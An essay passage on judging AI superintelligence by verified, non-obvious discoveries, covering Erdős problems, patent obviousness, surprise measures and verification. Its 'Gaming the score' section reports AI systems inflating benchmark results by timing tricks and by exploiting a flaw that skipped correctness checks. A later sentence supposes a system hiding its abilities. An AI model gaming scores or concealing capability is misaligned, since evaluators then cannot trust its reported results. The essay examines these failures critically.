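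None of these figures is a definition, but they suggest a way to choose m. If a field normally yields r qualifying results a year, and its people keep working as before, a system that makes the whole field f times faster has to supply

m = (f − 1) × r × T

If a field produces four qualifying results a year, a fivefold speed-up over one year requires 16 results from the system, and a tenfold speed-up requires 36. If the field produces only one a decade, a fivefold speed-up over one year requires 0.4 of a result, so either the period T has to be longer or the multiplier m has to differ between domains. A rate alone is also weak evidence of difficulty. A system could multiply a field's output through a large amount of competent routine work, which is useful but would not meet the non-obviousness condition.

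A test at the other extreme requires only a single enormous discovery. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman, in a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, imagined a future model, GPT-8, that "figured out quantum gravity". The model would also have to explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, rather than superintelligence. He considers choosing what to work on the main part of human thinking. In the criterion's terms, this test sets k and m to 1 and compensates with an extremely high value condition and a strict attribution rule.

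The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora of Princeton has defended the possibility of a superhuman AI mathematician. *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025) reports his view that evidence of superintelligence is likely to appear in mathematics first. In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, the abstract of a talk, Arora traces scepticism to two beliefs. One is that human-made training data limits what AI can do. He answers that models can now generate their own new data and discover things beyond their original training. The other is that results such as Gödel's theorem set limits that no machine can pass. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. But a mathematician who writes a proof in that system faces the same limit, so the theorem doesn't stop a machine from proving more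 than people have. A superhuman mathematician would satisfy the criterion in one domain, or in ten if the list of domains counted ten branches of mathematics separately.

Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, set a broader goal. In his Nobel Turing Challenge, published in 2021, he called for AI systems that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050 with a high degree of autonomy. "Turing" refers to the question of whether anyone could tell such a system from a top human scientist. Kitano relies on an existing institution to judge the value of a discovery, but Nobel committees often wait decades before they reward one, which is much too slow for a regulator. He also expected machines to generate and test hypotheses on a huge scale, including many that no scientist would think worth trying. Benrimoh and colleagues would exclude a discovery that came from exhaustive search, so they and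 Kitano could disagree about whether the same result counted.

### Novel and learnable

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. They define both properties relative to an observer who watches the system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, n) be the observer's expected error in predicting product n after seeing the first t products. The products are novel if, for any fixed t, the error keeps growing as n increases. They are learnable if, for any fixed n, the error falls as t increases.

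Television static fails this definition because studying a thousand frames does not help predict the next one. A machine that repeats one tune also fails, because it soon stops surprising anyone. A research programme can pass, because each result would have surprised people a few years earlier but makes sense to those who have followed the work.

The definition does not require the products to be true or useful, so a stream of ever stranger fictional languages might qualify. Unlike the discovery criterion, however, it requires that somebody can learn from the results. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that an AI system will make discoveries using new mathematics that it cannot explain to people, and ask how anyone would then recognise that a significant discovery had occurred. A proof that a computer program had checked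 but no mathematician could follow could still qualify under the discovery criterion, though it might not count as learnable if the observer is human.

### What counts as an improvement

Improvement is easiest to define when a single score measures quality. Weather forecasters can compare predictions with the actual weather, so a new method improves on the old one if its error is smaller by more than chance variation would explain. If the typical error falls from 10.0 to 9.9 units but varies by 0.3 from one trial to the next, the drop doesn't yet demonstrate an improvement. Most practical problems involve several scores. A battery material that stores more energy but wears out in a week is better on one measure and worse on another. The rule must then either set the weight of each score in advance or accept only results that are better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest.

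A better score does not always bring better understanding. Shalyt and colleagues describe how neural networks such as GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, often predict more accurately than traditional numerical methods without any explicit representation of the physics. They compare this with Mayan astronomers, who forecast eclipses well but knew nothing of gravity. Under the discovery criterion, a forecast of record accuracy still counts as an improvement, provided that accuracy is the stated measure.

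For an open question, improvement means a correct answer, and a disproof counts as much as a proof. But open questions are too easy to find. For example, the product of two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before is new and correct but worthless. A useful rule would count only questions that appeared in print, or on an agreed list, before the system started, and preferably ones that specialists are known to have attempted. It would also have to specify how to treat partial answers, such as a proof that covers every case but one.

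In other fields, people judge quality by reading each other's work. A new interpretation of the causes of a war has no score and doesn't settle a question. Improvement can then mean only that qualified judges prefer the system's work to the best existing work without knowing which is which. Small panels are unreliable. If nine judges choose at random, six or more will favour the new work about a quarter of the time. With twenty judges, fifteen or more will favour it about 2% of the time. Benrimoh and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with physics and mathematics, where experts can establish that two theories are formally equivalent.

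Even in physics, a theory can be an improvement in one way but not in another. Copernicus's system, which put the Sun near the centre, predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Ptolemy's, so it would have scored hardly any better for accuracy. Astronomers disagreed about it for generations, and a panel that met soon after its publication in 1543 might well have voted against it.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. Scores work best for evaluating new solutions, while peers usually have to judge new frameworks over time. Their table gives AI examples of new solutions and new laws, but only a question mark for new frameworks. The paper dates from July 2026, before that autumn's AI proofs in mathematics. Shalyt and colleagues say the categories overlap. For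 example, Karl Schwarzschild's solution to Einstein's equations was technically one new solution, but it led physicists to black holes.

A criterion that counts improvements on the current record could classify two identical systems differently once AI systems set the records. Suppose a company switches on one system a year before the other. The first makes fifty discoveries, and by the time the second starts, the most accessible ones have already been made. The criterion could then classify only the first as superintelligent. Fixing the record at an earlier date, as DeepMind's definition does with the technology of 2010, would treat them more equally. But the second system may have read about the first one's discoveries, in which case repeating them would be weak evidence that it could have made them itself.

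### The argument and its weak points

The case for the criterion rests on four premises:

1. Experts have already searched these fields.
2. A system that finds what they missed has ability beyond theirs.
3. A system that does this in many fields has broad ability.
4. Outside checks show that its results are real and not artefacts of a test.

If all four are true, the system exceeds the experts in many domains, which is roughly what people have meant by superintelligence. Testing on open problems also avoids two faults of exams, which have a maximum score and whose answers may have been in the training data. The argument supports the claim that discoveries are sufficient for superintelligence, but not that they are necessary.

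The first premise is weaker for some questions than others because experts search very unevenly. Altman guessed in the August 2025 interview that a significant new theorem might take one of the world's top mathematicians a thousand hours. If three people each spend a forty-hour week on a question and give up, they have spent only 120 hours on it. A system that answers it may just have done work that nobody had time for. The premise is much stronger for problems that people badly wanted to solve and have repeatedly failed to solve over a long period.

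The second premise is most open to objection because finding what experts missed doesn't always take greater ability. Galileo's telescope revealed four moons of Jupiter that naked-eye astronomers had overlooked, but that didn't make the telescope more intelligent than the astronomers. An AI system may have a comparable advantage in reading. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that it can draw on more of the available knowledge than any human could process, so it may connect two results that no single person had seen together. One reply is that a telescope doesn't decide where to look or what the moons mean, whereas a system that works out a new theory has done what people call thinking. That reply is convincing for a result that needed a new idea, but less so for one that needed only wide reading or a vast number of attempts. The distinction may matter less to someone worried about what the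 system can do, since the discoveries are just as powerful either way.

Breadth, the subject of the third premise, is hard to establish because successes in different domains may not be independent. Suppose a lesser system has a 5% chance of a lucky qualifying result in each of ten domains. If the chances are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one success but only about a 1% chance of three or more. Requiring success in three domains would then exclude nearly all systems that were merely lucky. But if one technique works in every domain where a computer can score candidate answers automatically, successes will tend to occur together, and they would reflect one powerful ability that applies in all ten domains.

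The fourth premise relies too heavily on checking. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that this is the statement mathematicians cared about, or that the system found the proof without help. Checking individual results also can't correct for selective reporting. If a company tries 10,000 problems and announces only the 20 that its system solved, all 20 solutions may be correct and the public may still greatly overestimate how often the system succeeds. To prevent this, the company could register the problems and the budget before it starts, and publish the failures along with the discoveries.

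## What makes an improvement non-obvious

A result can be new to the system that produced it, new to the world, or beyond what skilled people would have reached by routine work. The discovery criterion requires a result to be both new to the world and beyond routine work, but announcements of AI discoveries often don't distinguish between the three. A child who works out Pythagoras's theorem without help has found something new only to the child. A measurement of tomorrow's rainfall in Oslo will be new to the world, but it is routine work for anyone with a gauge.

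In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Psychological creativity is hard to establish in a language model, because the model may have read the answer during training. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes an example from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. They asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, how many parity checks an error-correcting code needs to avoid a certain family of patterns. After several false arguments, the model gave an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound, and the researchers then found a construction that matched it. They later learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had published the same answer with exactly the same proof nearly three years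 earlier. They could not tell from the proof whether the model had reconstructed Alon's argument or remembered it.

### Results that were already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues more than a thousand of them. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. The Decoder explains that "open" on the website meant only that he knew of no solution.

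These were still impressive searches. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution from a screenshot of the problem. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a side comment in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. The relevant paper for Problem 515 didn't mention Erdős or his question and used different vocabulary.

Rediscoveries continued after that. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. A team led by Google DeepMind then ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and addressed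 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of the 13 as apparently new and eight as already solved, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine.

Through the end of June 2026, a wiki tracking this work listed 57 problems on which AI had worked largely alone and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody found such work afterwards. The categories overlap and include partial solutions, but the counts suggest that about 30% of the results that first looked new (24 of 81) had a precedent.

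Novelty is a claim that something doesn't exist, so the evidence for it is a search that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an earlier solution exists, and that a literature search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Language models have made such searches much easier. In late 2025, Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting failed AI searches on the website as evidence that a problem was open. Curated lists still contain mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one problem after a second review found its answer in the literature.

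Archaeology had a similar case in 2026. On 18 October Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, set AI agents to look for Maya ruins in public lidar data, which maps the ground using laser pulses that pass through gaps in the forest canopy. The agents examined about 1,200 square kilometres and flagged a hilltop with a plaza and a pyramid at least eight metres tall. They found no mention of it in the literature, and Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History replied that its register had no site there. Miotti announced the discovery, then added a correction on 11 November. *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours* now explains that archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, which the agents had missed. *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the archaeologist Sarah Parcak as saying that absence from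 the government's database "doesn't mean it is unknown/unmapped".

Even if nobody had known about the site, the find would probably have failed the non-obviousness condition. Archaeologists already use lidar to find ruins under forests, and in 2024 a team found a Maya city in Mexico this way. Miotti's 48 agents looked at images one by one, following a precise guide, which trained people could also have done, but more slowly.

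### The standard in patent law

US patent law has a well-developed standard for deciding whether something new is also non-obvious. Section 103 of the patent statute, which dates from 1952, bars a patent if the invention as a whole "would have been obvious" to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the application's filing date. According to the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), the law presumes that this imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work, called the prior art.

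The Supreme Court set out how to apply the section in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a case about a plough for stony ground. A court or examiner has to:

1. determine what the prior art contains;
2. identify the differences between the prior art and the invention;
3. establish the level of ordinary skill in the field.

Patent examiners and courts decide whether the differences between an invention and earlier work would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. They can also consider objective signs, including commercial success, a long-standing unmet need, failed attempts by others and unexpected results.

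Most inventions combine things that already existed, so lower courts adopted a further test. A combination was obvious only if something would have led a skilled person to make it, such as a suggestion in an earlier document or the nature of the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, the test was partly a defence against hindsight. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court ruled that the lower court had applied the test too rigidly. The Court described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can use an old device for a new purpose and fit several patents together "like pieces of a puzzle". It also held that a combination can be obvious because it was obvious to try, which applies when there are only a few known options.

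The skilled person knows all the prior art, so this standard already addresses the objection that an AI system may succeed only because it has read more than anyone else. If two published results combine in a predictable way, the combination is legally obvious even if no living person has read both.

Patent law requires an invention to be non-obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but that standard is too low for superintelligence. The United States grants more than 300,000 patents a year, nearly all for human inventions, so producing something patentable is not superhuman. A definition of superintelligence would need to require improvements that are non-obvious to a leading specialist, or to a team of them.

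The failure of others is the objective sign that applies best to AI discoveries, provided that people tried to do what the system did. A long-felt need is good evidence that a treatment doctors have wanted for decades is non-obvious, but weaker evidence for the answer to a mathematical question that stayed open because few people cared. Unexpected results also apply to AI discoveries. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a battery that experts had at first refused to believe would work. Commercial success is the least useful sign, because theorems aren't sold and a company's marketing can sell a product with no new idea.

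### When skilled people use AI

In *Everything Is Obvious*, the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the patent standard has to rise as AI spreads. Once people in a field normally use inventive machines, the skilled person should be a person with such a machine, or the machine itself. The machine can consider all the prior art and can innovate, so more inventions will count as obvious. Abbott expects that everything will eventually become obvious as machines improve, which would end patents as they now exist. If the standard stayed human, too many patents could be granted for inventions made by machines, since work that was easy for them would still look inventive.

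Abbott thinks the change would make decisions more predictable, because they would depend on whether a machine could reproduce the invention, and that the higher bar would stop people from getting patents they no longer need as an incentive. The patent-law blog Written Description (2018) doubts both claims, with good reason. Whether a machine reproduces an invention depends on which machine is used, how much computing it gets and how someone words the request. A machine trained after the invention became public may also have descriptions of it in its training data. Some obvious ideas are expensive to test, so the incentive may still be needed. For example, a company might not pay for trials of an obvious drug without a patent.

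Abbott's argument also creates a puzzle for the discovery criterion, because the more useful and popular a system was, the less likely it would be to count as superintelligent. Suppose a company releases a system that makes remarkable discoveries, and every specialist starts to use it. Whatever the system can find on request would then be routine for skilled people, so its results would no longer be non-obvious.

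One solution is to give the skilled people every tool that was available on a stated date, except the system under test. DeepMind similarly gave its imaginary experts the technology of 2010. An evaluator can choose an early date to compare the system with people who have little help from AI, or a recent one to measure how far it goes beyond its predecessors.

### Measuring surprise

Patent law's interest in unexpected results suggests a way to put a number on non-obviousness. If experts gave a result a probability p before it appeared, its surprisal is

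log₂(1 ÷ p) bits

A result judged beforehand to have an even chance carries 1 bit of information, one with a 1 in 50 chance carries about 5.6 bits, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance carries about 10. The discovery criterion could require a minimum for every result, such as 5 bits.

It would be better to ask specialists how likely people in the field are to obtain a result within, say, five years without the system than to ask how likely the result is to be true. If specialists are 98% sure that a conjecture is true, scoring by that probability gives a disproof 5.6 bits and a proof only 0.03, although the proof might be much harder to find. The rule also has to specify how to combine the specialists' answers. If three specialists give chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, averaging the probabilities gives 4.6 bits, while averaging the bits gives 6.3.

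The experts need to answer before they hear the result, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, called hindsight bias, in 1975 with accounts of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who knew the outcome rated it more likely than readers who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

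A panel could avoid this by giving probabilities in advance for a published list of open problems. For a discovery that nobody had thought to list, specialists who had not yet heard of it could rate the real result alongside several invented ones, without knowing which was real.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by changing the scale of the grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in more than one way. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If √65 becomes the unit, a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at unit distance, and a large grid has almost 8n pairs. Choosing numbers with more such sums as n grows gives about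 n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen in any arrangement.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a computer-checked version of the proof that assumes two earlier theorems.

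The construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to find numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways, whereas the model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. Each system contains numbers of absolute value 1, which act as steps of unit length, and the supply of these numbers grows fast enough to outweigh the disadvantages of using a larger system. Specialists in algebraic number theory had known how to build suitable systems since the 1960s, but their relevance to points in the plane surprised mathematicians.

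Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, discussed the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives good evidence that the idea was non-obvious. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems like these and had failed. He had thought of letting them grow, but saw this as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explains why the route looked unpromising. The natural generalisation uses one larger system and lets the points spread out, but it only reproduces Erdős's bound, whichever system one chooses, and the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems.

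The failure of others is weaker evidence here than 80 years of attempts would suggest. Erdős believed his conjecture, so most people probably tried to prove it. Bloom argues that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

- spend a lot of time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture;
- believe that other number systems were worth exploring at length;
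- know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results would finish the job.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good mathematician has an independent 1 in 10 chance of meeting each of the four conditions. Then 1 in 10,000 would meet all four, or 13.3 bits. But if someone persuades mathematicians to spend months looking for a counterexample, those mathematicians already meet the first two conditions, so each has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting the other two, or 6.6 bits.

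Melanie Matchett Wood makes a similar point without numbers. She believes that if experts like the nine had gathered a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had worked for about as long as they later spent studying the AI's solution, they would have found one. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to gather them. Hindsight may have influenced her estimate, and Tsimerman warns in the same paper that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. If she is right, the result was non-obvious to individual specialists, but a well-chosen team that knew what to look for could have found it. The result would then meet the discovery criterion's non-obviousness condition as worded, because assembling number theorists to refute a widely believed conjecture is not routine. But it would be weaker evidence that the system's ability exceeds that of human experts.

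The surprise measure also needs care in this case. On 16 April Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within a month. He was less impressed when he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he would have found a proof "truly incredible". A measure based on whether people believed the conjecture would have reversed his ranking and put the disproof above a proof.

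Boden's classification helps explain Bloom's reaction. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted way of thinking, as a chess player does with a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself. Her examples include August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, made when chemists pictured carbon compounds as open chains. The unit distance disproof combines two branches of mathematics and explores a generalisation of Erdős's grid, but Bloom notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

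These types don't describe how hard an idea was to reach. A clock radio is an obvious combination, but specialists missed the one behind the unit distance disproof for decades. A criterion could require transformational discoveries, but researchers may take a generation to recognise one.

### Search and insight

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He did not claim that this had happened, but many people object to AI discoveries on similar grounds, arguing that a massive search can produce impressive results without any insight.

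Gowers and his colleagues have a rough way to make the difference precise. They measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need in order to reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Short but surprising hints should count for more than their length. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to write down, but an expert who gives the conjecture a 2% chance of being false gets 5.6 bits from it.

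On this measure, a system that can make a million attempts can do without about 20 bits of hints, because 2^20 is about a million. A proof that needs 60 bits would take about 10^18 blind attempts, so the system would have to guess much better than chance. Insight is whatever lets a searcher succeed in far fewer attempts than blind search would need, and it comes in degrees. Gowers suspects, though he describes this as wild speculation, that the unit distance disproof needs a fairly short sequence of hints and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer one.

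OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one without special machinery for searching through proof strategies. Arul Shankar, who read an account of its reasoning, reports that it went quickly through a vast array of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. That sounds like a mixture of search and judgement. However, OpenAI's published account, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a rewritten summary, so it is a poor guide to how much the model tried and discarded. OpenAI also ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them.

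A defender of the discovery criterion can reply that the method doesn't matter, which is also the rule in patent law. Section 103 says that the way someone made an invention does not count against it, and a note in the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter* adds that it makes no difference whether the invention came from "long toil and experimentation" or "a flash of genius". A drug that a company finds by screening a million compounds cures people just as well as one that a chemist thought of in a moment of insight. Human research is partly a search too. When a thousand specialists try different ideas and one succeeds, people don't usually discount the success because the others failed.

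This reply is convincing about what a system has achieved, but less so about what it will be able to do in other domains. Search works best where attempts take little time and money and a computer can check them, as in mathematics or the programming tasks given to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. According to *From Solvers to Research*, OpenAI reported that its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, involved about 10,000 agents working at once and 130 billion tokens of output in 88 hours. Nobody could test 10,000 drugs on patients in that time. A system that needs thousands of attempts per discovery may therefore do very well in mathematics but make little progress in medicine, while one that needs only a few could do well in both. Setting the criterion's budget separately for each domain would account for this difference without requiring a definition of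 insight.

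## How a discovery is verified and credited

Answers differ in how hard they are to check as well as how hard they are to find. A computer can check a formal proof in hours or days, while doctors may need ten years to learn whether a drug helps. Any check counts under the discovery criterion if it does not depend on trusting the system, but checks differ in what they establish and how they fail.

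| Check | What it establishes | Usual time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Hours or days, once a formal proof exists | The formal statement isn't the intended one |
| Scored program | The program got this score on this test | Seconds to days | The program exploits the test |
| Laboratory replication | Other people can produce the effect | Months to years | Hidden differences in materials or method |
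| Clinical trial | The treatment changes the measured outcome in patients like these | Years | The measured outcome is a poor stand-in for health |
| Use in the field | The result works under real conditions | Days to decades | There is nothing to compare it with |

### Proof checkers

A formal proof breaks every line of argument into steps so basic that a computer program such as Lean can check each one. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it was not formally verified until November 2026.

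Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, that human reviewers had missed. Automatic translation can also go wrong. Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalised 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as "riddled with errors".

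Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the conjecture would have a one-line proof, because any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both parts are odd. Lean would accept this proof, and every step would be valid. Real mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this convention can write a statement that is trivial, false or about something else. A checked proof may also depend on unchecked assumptions. The formal version of the unit distance proof, for example, assumes two earlier theorems.

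This risk is manageable because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean. People can trust the result without reading those lines, but they have to read the final statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms it uses, and then run the checker. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, have verified the proof.

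Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs. Mathematicians still had to verify the rest by reading the arguments.

### Experiments, trials and use

Laboratory replication is slower, and its results are often unclear. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After eight years it had finished only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out details that other laboratories needed. The typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. Even so, a failed replication doesn't prove the first result wrong, since the second team may have used slightly different cells.

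A clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. The result can still mislead if the outcome is only a stand-in for health. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. An AI system that invented such a drug would have improved the stated measure while increasing deaths.

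Using a result in the field shows how much it matters outside the test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in the training of the company's Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up about a twentieth of the total. Field use rarely has a control group, though. If a factory's output rises after a new manager introduces an AI-designed process, the manager may have caused the rise rather than the process.

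### Gaming the score

A score is quick and looks objective, but it invites specification gaming. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images that researchers use to test image recognition. In a public contest, people try to train a network to 94% accuracy on it in the shortest time, using a single A100 graphics processor. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes one of the fast methods. The record later fell to 2.59 seconds, and then an AI system from the company Hiverge cut it to 1.98 seconds.

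*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a 2026 test in which the research group Fulcrum asked three AI models for a faster CIFAR speedrun. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat Hiverge's record, and the automatic scorer put its improvement at 22.0%. Fulcrum then removed the changes that lowered the measured time without making the program faster, and timed the remaining code over 200 runs. The improvement shrank to 7.6%, for a time of 1.828 seconds.

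Some of the code had prepared the training images before the clock started. Other attempts resubmitted the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine, or waited 60 untimed seconds to let the processor cool. The real improvement came from training first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on slightly larger ones, and finally on the full 32 by 32, so the early steps needed much less computation. The technique was common in contests on ImageNet, a larger set of images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Carrying it over is a verified improvement, though a patent examiner might well call it obvious to try. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, lists the record as unacknowledged and mentions the gaming.

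In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors. It claimed that this code ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outsiders reran the code and found that one program, supposedly about 150 times faster, was about three times slower. The system had exploited a memory flaw in Sakana's evaluation software that let some programs skip the correctness check. Sakana admitted the mistake and said it would revise its paper.

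In both cases the code under test could affect its own score, so the check depended on trusting the system. A safer check would have outsiders run the finished program on their own machines, time everything it does, and compare its output on new inputs with that of a slow but trusted version. People also examine large gains more closely than small ones. A 150-fold gain attracts sceptics within hours, but few would have questioned a gain of 22% if Fulcrum had not audited its own result.

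### Where checking is expensive

METR observes that problems whose progress can be measured by a single number are generally easy to validate. Most science has no such number, and scientists judge each other's work on qualitative grounds. The discovery criterion is therefore biased towards fields where results are easy to check. Suppose a system produces 100 equally good results a year in each of mathematics, medicine and foreign policy. If people can verify 95 of the mathematical results within the year, 5 of the medical results and none of the foreign policy results, the system will look like a narrow mathematical tool.

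A narrow mathematical tool could produce the same record, and there is reason to expect some narrowness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, explains that computers can check formal proofs without human oversight, which gives developers almost unlimited training feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Easy checking thus makes systems more capable in a field and makes that ability easier to see. The record alone doesn't show how much of the imbalance comes from each effect.

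Strategy is hard to check because nobody can rerun a war with a different plan, and a plan that worked may have done so only because the enemy blundered. Simulated wars allow reruns, but they measure skill at the simulation. Policy is a little easier to check. A government can try a job scheme in 50 randomly chosen towns and compare them with 50 others, though it can't do this with a constitution or a peace treaty. Philosophers don't agree on what would settle many of their questions. A panel of them could vote on a system's arguments, but a system might win the vote just by being very persuasive.

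Because the criterion is only a sufficient condition, a system's lack of verified discoveries in a field does not imply that it lacks ability there, though people will be tempted to read it that way. A lawmaker who did so could overlook a system's ability to plan better than any government, which is the ability that people who fear a takeover worry about most. A system that concealed its ability would also have no verified discoveries. It is safer to assume that the criterion gives no information about fields without good checks.

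### Ability that people cannot grade

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that expert judgment becomes a less reliable measure of systems as they improve. His main example is chess. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked programs correctly. By the late 1990s this method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. People now rank chess programs by having them play each other, but most fields have no such contest.

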